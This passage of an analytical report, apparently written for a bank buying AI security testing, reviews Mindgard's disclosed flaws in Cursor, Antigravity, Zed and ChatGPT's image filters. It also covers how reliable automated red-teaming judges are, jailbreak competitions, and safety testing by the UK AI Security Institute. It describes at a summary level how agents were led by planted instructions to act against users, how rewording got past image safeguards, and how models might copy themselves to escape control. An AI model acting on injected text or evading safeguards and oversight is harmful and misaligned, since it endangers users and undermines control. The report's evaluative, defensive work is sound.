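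An earlier Mindgard claim was also imprecise. On 17 March 2026 the company said its platform had identified more than 80 publicly reported flaws in the past 90 days, in products including Antigravity, but it had published its Antigravity finding 112 days earlier.

### Cursor and a familiar software fault

Anysphere's Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a flaw in the Windows version. If a developer opened a project folder in which an attacker had planted a malicious program, Cursor could run the program without asking. The program would then have the same access to the computer as the developer, including to any passwords or employer's code stored there.

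Mindgard found the flaw on 15 December 2025 and emailed Cursor's security address the same day. It followed up several times before Cursor's head of security replied, blaming a failure in the company's automated handling of reports. Mindgard then resubmitted the report through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform through which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. HackerOne closed the report as out of scope, reopened it when Mindgard objected, and reproduced the flaw. Mindgard says Cursor then stopped answering. It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* lists unanswered requests in February, March and April for an update.

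Mindgard published the flaw on 14 July 2026, 211 days after first reporting it, when no fix was available. It complained that Cursor had kept releasing new versions during that time, though the number is "more than 70" in one part of its post and "197+" in another.

An unnamed Cursor spokesperson first told the news site Dark Reading that the company was addressing the problem. Its fuller answer, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), defended the original decision. Cursor said that customers choose which projects to open, and that its bounty scheme generally excludes flaws that depend on malicious files already being there. It called the practical risk limited, since the attack worked only on Windows and only if the folder contained the planted program. Customers who open untrusted projects could turn on Workspace Trust, which opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Cursor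 admitted that it had not told the researcher its decision promptly.

Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* replied that developers open unfamiliar projects every day and expect to read the contents, not run them. It added that Workspace Trust is off by default and that the restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. The Hacker News (2025) had reported the default setting the previous September, when Oasis Security showed a different way for a malicious project to run code in Cursor, so Cursor knew about this general danger three months before Mindgard's report. Mindgard has the better argument, because customers cannot take responsibility for a choice that the software never shows them. A company can reasonably refuse to pay for a report, but it still has to decide whether its customers need a fix.

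Cursor fixed the flaw in August 2026, at most seven weeks after publication, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Cursor had treated the report as out of scope for months, so the publicity very probably led it to fix the flaw sooner.

VulnCheck (2026), a security company that can issue CVE numbers, added the flaw to the register three days after Mindgard published it and credited Mindgard with the discovery. It scored the severity at 8.7 or 8.8 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system. Both scores count as "high", although Mindgard called the flaw "critical", a rating that starts at 9.0.

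By Mindgard's account, the attack needed no prompt injection, jailbreak or other manipulation of a model. VulnCheck classed the flaw as a long-established type, in which software looks for a helper program in a place that an attacker can control. Mindgard lists several other developer tools that had the same weakness and were fixed by running helper programs only from trusted locations, so security engineers already knew how to prevent it. Cursor fixed its flaw the same way. A tool that only sends hostile messages to a model would not have found the flaw, so the bank would need an ordinary penetration test of the software around its assistant as well as AI red-teaming.

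### Antigravity and Zed

Google released Antigravity, its code editor with an AI agent, on 18 November 2025, and Mindgard found a flaw in it the next day. Mindgard's *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025) explains that a malicious project could plant code elsewhere on the user's computer. The code then ran every time Antigravity started, even with no project open, and remained after the user removed and reinstalled the program.

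This flaw let instructions in a project take Antigravity's agent outside the project folder, despite a setting meant to keep it inside. The agent was designed to obey such instructions. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) reports that the attack worked under the strictest settings available. Antigravity asks users whether they trust a project, but its AI features do not work if they say no, so the question offers little protection.

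Google closed the report within two days as "Intended Behavior" and said it already knew about the issue. Its public list of known issues covered data theft through injected instructions, and the agent running commands when the user had allowed it to do so automatically. Mindgard argued that its finding was neither, and Google reopened the report the same day. Mindgard says Google widened the wording of the data theft item on 25 November without telling it. Mindgard published the flaw that day. Google then passed the report to the product team to decide whether a fix was needed, and said the flaw did not seem severe enough for a reward.

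Mindgard also denies that the flaw was prompt injection, arguing that the agent was obeying a source it was built to trust. That argument is weak, because an attacker's text still got the agent to act against the user's interests. Mindgard's argument about the other item is stronger, because Google's list invited reports of commands running when the automatic setting was off, which was how Mindgard had configured Antigravity.

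Google does not appear to have announced a fix for this flaw. AVID (2026), an outside register of AI flaws, credits Mindgard and its researcher Aaron Portnoy, but it repeats Mindgard's description almost word for word and gives no impact rating, so it does not independently confirm the flaw. Other researchers found related problems in Antigravity that month. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which hidden text on a web page got the agent to collect a user's credentials and code and send them to an attacker.

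The makers of Zed, another code editor, responded very differently. In November 2025 Mindgard told them that opening a malicious project could run an attacker's commands. According to Mindgard's *Zed IDE Vulnerabilities & Coordinated Disclosure*, Zed's makers quickly confirmed the findings, fixed similar weaknesses that Mindgard had not demonstrated, and let Mindgard check the new version before release. Mindgard published the flaw on 17 December, 31 days after reporting it. John Swanson, Zed's head of security, said in Mindgard's March announcement that his company had been able to act on the reports quickly. His statement is one of the few public confirmations of Mindgard's reports by a product's maker.

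### ChatGPT's images and Sora's instructions

The flaw in ChatGPT was a guardrail failure. In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard's researchers had got ChatGPT to generate sexualised images and scenes of graphic violence. Mindgard says its researchers did not ask for those subjects. The harm was limited to the images, because the attack gave no access to anyone's data or computer.

OpenAI had several chances to block these images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes software that screens the written request, any picture the user uploads, and the generated image before the user sees it. Any image that reached Mindgard's researchers had therefore passed the last check, which should work however the attacker words the request.

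Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and first received an automated reply, according to Nairametrics, a Nigerian business news site that summarised the BBC's report. OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but the researchers easily got around this. Malwarebytes, a security software company, wrote that as of 22 June Mindgard had apparently received no proper response to its report, although OpenAI had answered the BBC.

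OpenAI told the BBC it had added safeguards. Mindgard says it tested again and still got such images by slightly changing the wording. Earlier, OpenAI said it had fixed a flaw that allowed nude deepfakes of real people, but the researchers found another way to make them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, describes a newer model with the same basic protections and some additions. Without a new test by someone other than Mindgard or OpenAI, it is unclear whether the additions stop this attack.

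The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fix. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* accepts a filter as a remedy for a flaw in an AI model, but may keep a case open if simple rewording gets past the filter. OpenAI's first block would fail that test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that patches for machine-learning flaws often close the hole only partly and can make the system more expensive or less effective. A company that blocks the worst cases may therefore have done what it reasonably can, even if a researcher correctly reports that the flaw remains.

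Mindgard begins some attacks by obtaining a system's hidden instructions, and it cites Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, and the coding assistant Cline as examples. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. OWASP's guidance says that leaked instructions are not a real risk in themselves. Mindgard disagrees because the instructions can reveal what tools a system has and how it decides what to allow, and it says that reading Antigravity's instructions helped it plan its attack on that product. Both positions are reasonable. A leak does little damage if the operator's text contains no secrets and ordinary software enforces the permissions. In Mindgard's total, though, a leak like Sora's could count as much as the Cursor flaw.

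| Product | Kind of flaw | Reported to maker | Published | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Ordinary software fault | 15 December 2025 | 14 July 2026 | Yes, in August 2026 |
| Zed | Unsafe handling of a project's settings | 16 November 2025 | 17 December 2025 | Yes |
| Google Antigravity | Agent's permissions | 19 November 2025 | 25 November 2025 | Not confirmed |
| ChatGPT images | Guardrail failure | May 2026 | June 2026 | OpenAI added safeguards; Mindgard says the flaw remained |
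| Sora 2 | Leaked instructions | Unclear | By December 2025 | Unclear |

### Did people or software find them?

Mindgard gives its software most of the credit in announcements. In August it said its "technology" had discovered the flaws, and in March that the platform had identified them. It gives the software less credit in its reports on individual flaws. It attributes the Antigravity discovery to "our team leveraging Mindgard technology", which could mean anything from the software finding the flaw automatically to a person using it for one step.

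The named finders of these flaws are people. Portnoy wrote the report on Cursor and shares credit for the Antigravity research. TechCentral.ie (2026) credits the ChatGPT findings to red-teaming by specialists, including Jim Nightingale. Mindgard now lists Portnoy as chief product officer and has a vice-president of research, Rich Smith, so it still employs experienced people to look for flaws.

The kinds of flaw also suggest that people did much of the work. The platform's documented attacks are messages to a running application, which might reveal a guardrail failure or leaked instructions but not normally a memory error in NVIDIA's software, which someone usually finds by examining the code. But 80 flaws in 90 days is nearly one a day, which a small team could hardly manage without some automation. The researchers may have used AI tools to read code, though those tools need not be part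 of the product customers buy.

Mindgard says on its disclosures page that what researchers learn from the flaws feeds its knowledge base and strengthens its platform. Brear, the chief executive, describes turning researchers' expertise into software. That is a plausible way to improve a product, and a customer may benefit from a flaw that a person found. But it also makes the total of 156 weak evidence of what the software would find by itself in the bank's assistant. Mindgard could settle the matter by publishing which flaws the platform found without help.

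### Publishing an unfixed flaw

Mindgard says it practises coordinated disclosure, reporting a flaw privately to the maker and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed delay. Its policy is inconsistent about the delay. One passage sets a 90-day deadline, but a later one gives the publication date as 30 days after Mindgard's first report. Makers who show progress can get extensions, usually up to 30 days at a time. Mindgard can also change the timetable at its sole discretion, and one of its executives, typically the head of research, approves each publication.

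When Mindgard published the Cursor flaw, it argued that users could not protect themselves from a danger they did not know about. It advised individuals to open untrusted projects only on an isolated system, and gave administrators a way to block the attack. Many users probably never saw the advice, but a company's security team could have acted on it the same day. Publication also put pressure on Cursor, which responded publicly after months of silence and then fixed the flaw.

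Attackers could also read the post, which VulnCheck marks as containing an exploit, meaning a working way to use the flaw. Mindgard itself put Cursor's users at more than seven million, and those on Windows had no fix until August. On 17 July CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, recorded that a demonstration of the attack existed. It did not record any real attacks, but victims may not notice or report them.

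Mindgard could have published less, since administrators needed some technical detail to block the attack but not a complete demonstration. However, withholding the demonstration might not have delayed attackers for long, because the flaw was simple and the advice administrators needed revealed much of it. Mindgard's policy also allows it to bring in an outside coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, when a maker does not respond. A coordinator has nothing to sell, so it would be better placed than Mindgard to decide when to publish.

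Mindgard and its investors gain from publicity. The company announced its $30m Series A 29 days after the Cursor post and used Cursor, Antigravity and ChatGPT as selling points. One investor, .406 Ventures, put a Forbes story about the Antigravity flaw on its news page under the headline *Google's Hot New AI Coding Tool Was Hacked A Day After Launch* (2025). Companies in this position have reasons to choose famous products, describe flaws as severe and publish while the press is interested.

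These incentives do not explain the Cursor case well, because Mindgard waited seven months, well past both deadlines in its policy, and had good reason to publish by then. Its Antigravity disclosure is harder to defend, because Mindgard published six days after reporting the flaw and four days after Google reopened the case, during the editor's launch week. Mindgard could argue that Google had already declined to fix the flaw and that no setting protected users. But a few more weeks would have shown whether Google meant to act, and Mindgard had just begun giving Zed a month.

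Makers are partly to blame for such disputes. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a flaw. Where companies did have a policy, jailbreaks were among the problems they most often excluded. Someone who gets a chatbot to produce abusive images may therefore find that nobody is obliged to read their report, which makes going to a journalist more attractive.

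*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposes a separate process for such cases because the established one was designed for software security, and reports of other AI harms are handled ad hoc. The usual rule of waiting for a patch before publishing works for a fault like Cursor's, which one update can remove, but works poorly for ChatGPT's images, where each fix may last only until someone rewords the request.

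## How far can the results of automated red-teaming be trusted?

If an automated tool freezes a card in the bank's test database, the bank has good evidence of a flaw. The percentages in the tool's report are much weaker evidence, as is a report that lists no flaws. Both depend on how well the judge works, how many attacks the tool sent and how closely those attacks resemble a real fraudster's.

### False alarms and missed successes

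Suppose a tool makes 1,000 attempts against the bank's assistant, and 40 of them (4%) succeed. The judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. It therefore flags 36 of the 40 successes, but also 48 of the 960 failures. The report shows 84 successes, or 8.4%, which is more than twice the true rate, and more than half of those 84 are false positives.

The false alarms outnumber the real successes because the assistant resists most attacks, so the judge has many more failed attacks to misclassify. If the assistant resisted all 1,000 attacks, the same judge would still count about 50 successes. If 400 attacks succeeded, it would count 390, which is nearly right. The judge's errors therefore matter most for well-defended systems.

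*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), gives the general formula. On average, the reported success rate is the share of successes the judge catches times the true success rate, plus the share of failures it wrongly flags times one minus the true rate. Here that is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.084. A bank that knew the judge's two error rates could calculate the true rate as (0.084 − 0.05) ÷ (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.04.

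To estimate the error rates, the bank's staff would have to label a sample of replies by hand and compare their labels with the judge's. The sample must include replies that the judge passed, because checking only flagged replies would reveal false alarms but not misses. The estimate would still be rough, because 300 replies picked at random would contain only about 12 real successes.

A 5% false-alarm rate is realistic even for a good judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of 400 and 330 replies. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks in the larger set and 3.9% in the smaller. JailbreakBench's judge, which asks a language model for one overall verdict, was right about 85.5% of the smaller set,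 but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were successful attacks. In that set, 22% of the replies were successful attacks, far more than a well-defended assistant would produce, so the bank should expect false alarms to make up a larger share of its flagged replies.

Mu's results have limits. All the replies were in English. The researchers who made JADES also made the larger set, though JADES came first on the smaller set too, which a rival judge's makers built. Mu ran five of the six judges on the same language model, so the results compare the judges' methods, and a judge might do better or worse with the model its makers chose.

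A judge can also make the opposite error and miss many successes, and a high pass mark makes the effect larger. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject, such as explosives. If a judge missed a quarter of successes, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of the requests would score 67.5% and not count as universal.

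Automated red-teaming can also measure the wrong thing. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six guardrail products for Mindgard and Lancaster University and evaded all of them, at widely differing rates. They counted a missed detection as a success, but it may cause no harm because the model behind the guardrail may still refuse the request.

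In *SoK*, a review of guardrail research, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measure separately how often attacks get past a guardrail and how often they succeed. Suppose 60 of 100 attacks get past the bank's guardrail and the assistant refuses 50 of those 60. The guardrail missed 60% of the attacks, but only 10% succeeded. Someone choosing a guardrail needs the 60% figure, while a bank estimating its own risk needs the 10% figure.

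### When a test finds nothing

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row. So if the tool reports no successes in 300 tries, the bank can be fairly confident that the true rate is not much above 1%, but it can't rule out 1% itself. Dividing three by the number of tries gives a good approximation of this upper limit. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the tool would need about 3,000 tries without a success.

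Judge errors complicate this too. If the judge misses 10% of successes, a report of no successes in 300 tries is compatible with a true rate of about 1.1%. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of failures would report about 15 successes in 300 tries even if every attack had failed. A report of no successes therefore means that the judge rarely raises false alarms or that someone removed them. If someone removed them, the bank should ask how they decided which were false.

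The calculation also covers only the kind of attack the tool sent. If it sent 300 different messages from its attack library, the result applies to the library as a whole, but a fraudster can write a message that isn't in it.

Automated red-teaming can find no universal jailbreaks even when many exist. In FAR.AI's tests in July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each of four models, and none was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 1,000 were a fair sample, up to about 0.3% of all combinations (three divided by 1,000) could still be universal jailbreaks. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain.

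The tests also left out methods that adapt to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. They say that meeting their standard "does not guarantee a secure model". Failing it is much more informative, because it shows that cheap, publicly known techniques work against the model.

### Comparing success rates

Promptfoo warns that success rates depend on the number of tries, the test messages and the judge, and experiments now support this. Chouldechova and colleagues found comparisons in published jailbreak research that they liken to judging two drugs by comparing three-year survival on one with two-year survival on the other.

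In one comparison, a new attack method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The new method collected 392 replies to each harmful request and picked the one that looked most harmful, while the older method got a single reply. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98%. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore does not show that the new method is better.

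Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from another study and sent each one 50 times, without any jailbreak, to an older Meta model, Llama 2 7B Chat. They used a setting that made the replies highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that a tool can achieve a high success rate mainly by repeating requests, even if its attacks are not sophisticated. A bank comparing suppliers could ask each one how often the same requests succeed when they are simply repeated without a jailbreak.

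Some of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A tool that uses test messages like these will report failures when an assistant answers reasonable questions.

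Using the same tool and judge for both systems does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of the replies from each. The reported success rates are 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly missed successes on the second.

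Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who noticed that their judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. If the bank uses one tool to choose between two models for its assistant, it should check the judge's errors on each one separately.

### Automated and human attackers

Even with a perfect judge, a tool can only report the flaws its attacks expose, so it matters whether software attacks as well as people do. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared human and automated attacks for Dreadnode, the testing company that CrowdStrike is buying. They used records from Dreadnode's public hacking site, where 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Players typically had to extract a secret code from a protected chatbot.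 The site checked the codes itself, so the results did not depend on a judge's opinion.

Players who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried it on, compared with 47.6% for players who worked only by hand. Successful manual attempts were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones. Only about 2% of messages succeeded, so most players who solved a challenge had failed many times first.

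Dreadnode benefits from this result because it sells automated testing, but the bigger problem is that players chose their own method. People who can write attack scripts are probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. The way Mulla and colleagues sorted the sessions may also have widened the gap. They initially labelled sessions of ten or fewer messages as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, so a curious visitor who sent three messages and left would normally count as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual sessions.

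Much of automation's advantage may therefore be persistence, which is still useful to the bank because that is what it would be buying. But the study does not show that software outperforms an expert who spends several days on one system.

FAR.AI's tests suggest that expertise still makes a large difference. Timm and colleagues tried the 1,000 random combinations of techniques and another 500 that specialists had put together from the same list.

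| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Specialists' combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini, although nobody had tailored them to either model. The specialists mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks. Across the five subjects and the two vulnerable models, the success rates of the two kinds of attack had a correlation of 0.93. So an automated scan without expert guidance may correctly show which parts of a system are weakest but greatly understate how weak they are. Only two models had any universal jailbreaks to compare, so this needs confirming on others.

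Microsoft's red team reached a similar view from experience. By October 2024 it had tested over 100 products in more than 80 exercises, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, and the growing workload had made fully manual testing impractical. The team used its own tool, PyRIT, to cover more risks, but kept people in charge of choosing targets and interpreting results. It found that language models could judge well enough whether a reply contained hate speech, but were less reliable in specialised subjects such as medicine and cyber security, so it used experts for those. The bank would probably need a compliance officer to judge whether its assistant had given usable advice on money laundering.

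In one of Microsoft's cases, an application processed videos with an outdated component, which an attacker could exploit with a malicious video file to reach the company's internal systems. A tool that only sends hostile messages to the model would have missed this flaw, as it would have missed the one Mindgard found in Cursor. The Microsoft paper was written by people who build and use such a tool, and it has no comparison group, so it is better evidence of what automated testing leaves out than of how much it finds.

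### Public competitions

Competitions give an idea of what determined people can find when money is at stake. Gray Swan, one of Mindgard's competitors, held one with the UK's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with prizes of $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. Over 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. One task was to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

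An AI system judged the entries first, and competitors could appeal to human experts. They had reason to appeal when the AI judge rejected a successful attack but not when it accepted a failed one, so the appeals probably corrected more missed attacks than false alarms.

The competition also shows how much a success rate depends on how successes are counted. About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* counts successes per user session, which gives an average of 12.7%. Every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour, so the rate is 100% when counted that way.

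Attacks hidden in outside data, such as a web page or a log entry, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. This suggests the bank should test payment references at least as thoroughly as the chat window, even though they take more work to test.

Gray Swan's researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. Most of the models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 tries. So an automated tool can be effective if people have supplied it with good attacks, some of which will work on models their inventors never tried. But the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, so the results are little guide to how well an average attack would do.

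*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, they had to plant text in something the agent would read, get the agent to do something harmful, and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to its user. In 39 of the 41 scenarios a program checked what the agent had done, so most results did not depend on an AI judge alone. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

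Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. If the models had only a few weaknesses, the success rate should have fallen as competitors used them up, so there were probably more to find when the competition ended.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to this kind of attack, because competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A fraudster writing a payment reference would normally have to guess both. However, competitors had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over a longer conversation. The ranking of models is also less certain than it looks from the figures, because competitors chose which models to attack and a few skilled people had a large influence. Where an AI judge assessed the agent's final reply, the pass mark was based on experience with earlier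 competitions and had not been tuned for this one.

Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios, because models and attacks change too quickly for a fixed test to stay useful. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. A bank's red-teaming report from last year is less useful for the same reason.

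### Do repairs hold up?

An unreliable judge can make it hard to tell from retesting whether a repair has worked. Suppose the bank's engineers cut the true success rate from 4% to 2%. With a judge that catches 90% of successes and counts 5% of failures as successes, the reported rate would fall only from 8.4% to 6.7%. Even if the repair had no effect, two runs of 1,000 attempts would differ by that much about one time in seven. With a perfect judge, chance would produce a fall from 4% to 2% less than one time in 100.

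There is little published evidence on whether repairs last. Nobody appears to have published the ideal study, which would test companies' AI applications, let their engineers make repairs, and then give the repaired versions to attackers who had not seen the first results.

FAR.AI compared two versions of xAI's Grok. Specialists' combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. But in the other four subjects, Timm and colleagues found about as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more overall against the newer version. It's unclear whether xAI fixed the biology weakness deliberately.

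The results for Anthropic and OpenAI are more encouraging. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or either company's newer models. This shows that strong protection against known techniques can carry over to newer models.

New attack techniques are harder to withstand. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted their methods easily got past some defences that had reported attack success rates of 0% against a fixed set of attacks. The bank can avoid the same mistake by withholding some of the successful attacks from its engineers and using them only for the retest.

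Microsoft's red team and developers put the Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attacks and repairs, covering many kinds of harm. The red team warns that a repair can create new risks, so one round is not enough. The team does not report success rates before and after each round, so readers cannot tell how much each round achieved.

Repairs outside the model are easier to trust. If the bank changes its lookup program to return only the logged-in customer's record, no prompt will make the assistant reveal someone else's balance through that program. Engineers can confirm this with ordinary software tests, without estimating a success rate. If they add a sentence to the assistant's instructions instead, they will have to keep testing whether it works.

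### Is red-teaming a show of security?

By January 2024, companies and regulators were already presenting red-teaming as a main way to control the risks of AI. Feffer and colleagues warned that month that it could become "security theater". They drew up a list of questions to guide future exercises and argued for using other kinds of evaluation alongside red-teaming.

Microsoft's red team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about the practice but says that no test can guarantee security. It argues that the aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. That standard is measurable, and it is sensible for a bank, which already accepts that it can't prevent all fraud. Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, and it varied more than a hundredfold between the models they tested.

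Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red-teaming used as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure is possible without estimating how often it happens. If a tester gets a bank's assistant to reveal another customer's balance, the bank needs to fix the assistant whether the attack works one time in ten or one in 1,000. They criticise the use of success rates to claim that one system is safer than another or that a repair has made a system safer.

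These replies answer the criticism only for buyers who act on the test results. The warning from 2024 still applies to a start-up that pays for a scan to show its customers a low percentage. The bank can guard against this by asking for the successful attacks, the number of attempts and the judge's error rates, and by having someone who didn't build the assistant attack it again after the fixes.

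## How does testing for enterprise buyers relate to red-teaming for AI safety?

The bank buys tests to learn what a fraudster could do to it. A government tests a new language model to learn how much harm the model could help someone do to the public, and whether the model might do harm that nobody asked for. In Britain this is mainly the job of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It concentrates on frontier models, the most capable ones. Model developers also hire commercial testers, such as the Israeli security company Irregular, to examine new models before release.

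### Six points of comparison

| | Enterprise red-teaming | Safety red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary? | A fraudster, a data thief or a hostile customer | Someone who wants help with serious harm, or the model itself |
| What counts as failure? | The application breaks the firm's rules, leaks its data or misuses its tools | The model gives real help with weapons or major cyber attacks, deceives people or evades control |
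| What access does the tester have? | Usually the application's own interface | Often the model before release, sometimes with details of its safeguards |
| Who pays? | The firm that runs the application | Taxpayers, for AISI; the developer, for a company such as Irregular |
| Who sees the results? | The firm and anyone it chooses to show | The developer and sometimes governments; the public usually gets a summary |
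| What happens after a failure? | The firm changes its instructions, filters or permissions | The developer strengthens the model's safeguards, and testers may try again |

The bank's adversary is a person who attacks its assistant. In safety tests, the adversary is often a user who wants the model's help to harm someone else, and some tests involve no hostile person at all. For example, AISI checks whether a model could copy itself to other computers, because that would help it escape human control.

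The bank decides what counts as failure. Its assistant fails if it recommends a share, though the same reply from a general chatbot would not interest AISI. Safety testers look for rarer and more serious failures, which are also harder to recognise. Any competent judge can tell whether a reply recommends a share, but it may take a biologist to tell whether instructions for a dangerous experiment would work.

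Mindgard's tool needs no access to the model's internals, according to AppSec Santa. Government testers often get more access. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. This helps testers find weaknesses faster than a criminal could. A test through the public interface is closer to a criminal's position, so it better shows what a buyer such as a bank faces today.

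AISI passes its findings to the developers but tells the public less. It chose not to compare named models or companies in its published overview of its tests, so a bank can learn from the overview that some safeguards are much weaker than others, but not which developers have the weaker ones. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's staff getting one system to explain how to make a lethal mixture at home. The newspaper agreed not to name the system, which protects the public from imitators but also spares the developer embarrassment.

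Fixes made after a safety test can protect far more people than fixes made after a test for one enterprise buyer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter out jailbreaks, before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the filters. This benefited everyone who rented those models, whereas a filter that a bank adds to its own assistant protects only that bank's customers.

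### AISI's tests of safeguards

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of work on more than 30 frontier systems. AISI found vulnerabilities in all of them, but for certain kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours.

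Protection varies just as much within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a leader of AISI's red team said that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. He attributed the stronger biological protection to companies' investment in specific safeguards, such as separate classifiers that detect dangerous conversations, rather than to more capable models. This explanation fits FAR.AI's own results for Grok, where protection clearly improved only for biology.

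Developers reasonably put most effort into subjects where misuse could kill many people, but the bank is worried about other harms. It should therefore not assume that a model with strong biological safeguards will refuse to explain money laundering.

These times are also rough. The 40-fold figure compares only two models, and the hours depend on the skill of AISI's testers and on what the developer has told them. Most criminals would need longer, or almost no time if someone published a working jailbreak. Expert attackers could still get past a leading developer's safeguards within a working day. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that AISI's red team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

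### Which testers do AISI and the developers name?

Mindgard, CybPass, Safe Intelligence, Trismik and Holistic AI do not appear in the titles or summaries of the posts that AISI published from February 2024 to 26 October 2026. Several partners do, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind and the Alan Turing Institute. The only commercial red-teaming company named is Irregular, which worked with AISI on a study of how much computing a test needs to reveal a model's full hacking ability.

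The developers name a similarly small group in their own accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI describe work with AISI and CAISI, and OpenAI has also given access to METR and Redwood Research, two American non-profits. Irregular has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. None of these accounts mentions a British university spin-out.

This is fairly good evidence that the spin-outs are not regular partners of AISI, though one could appear in the body of a post. It is weaker evidence about developers, who also credit testers in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. AISI's list doesn't cover those cards, but searching the 2026 ones for the companies' names would settle the question.

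Holistic AI's winning entry in OpenAI's contest comes closest to such a credit, but anyone could enter the contest. Mindgard tested ChatGPT and Sora without an invitation from OpenAI. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes Mindgard as a service for enterprise security teams.

### The case that they are one craft

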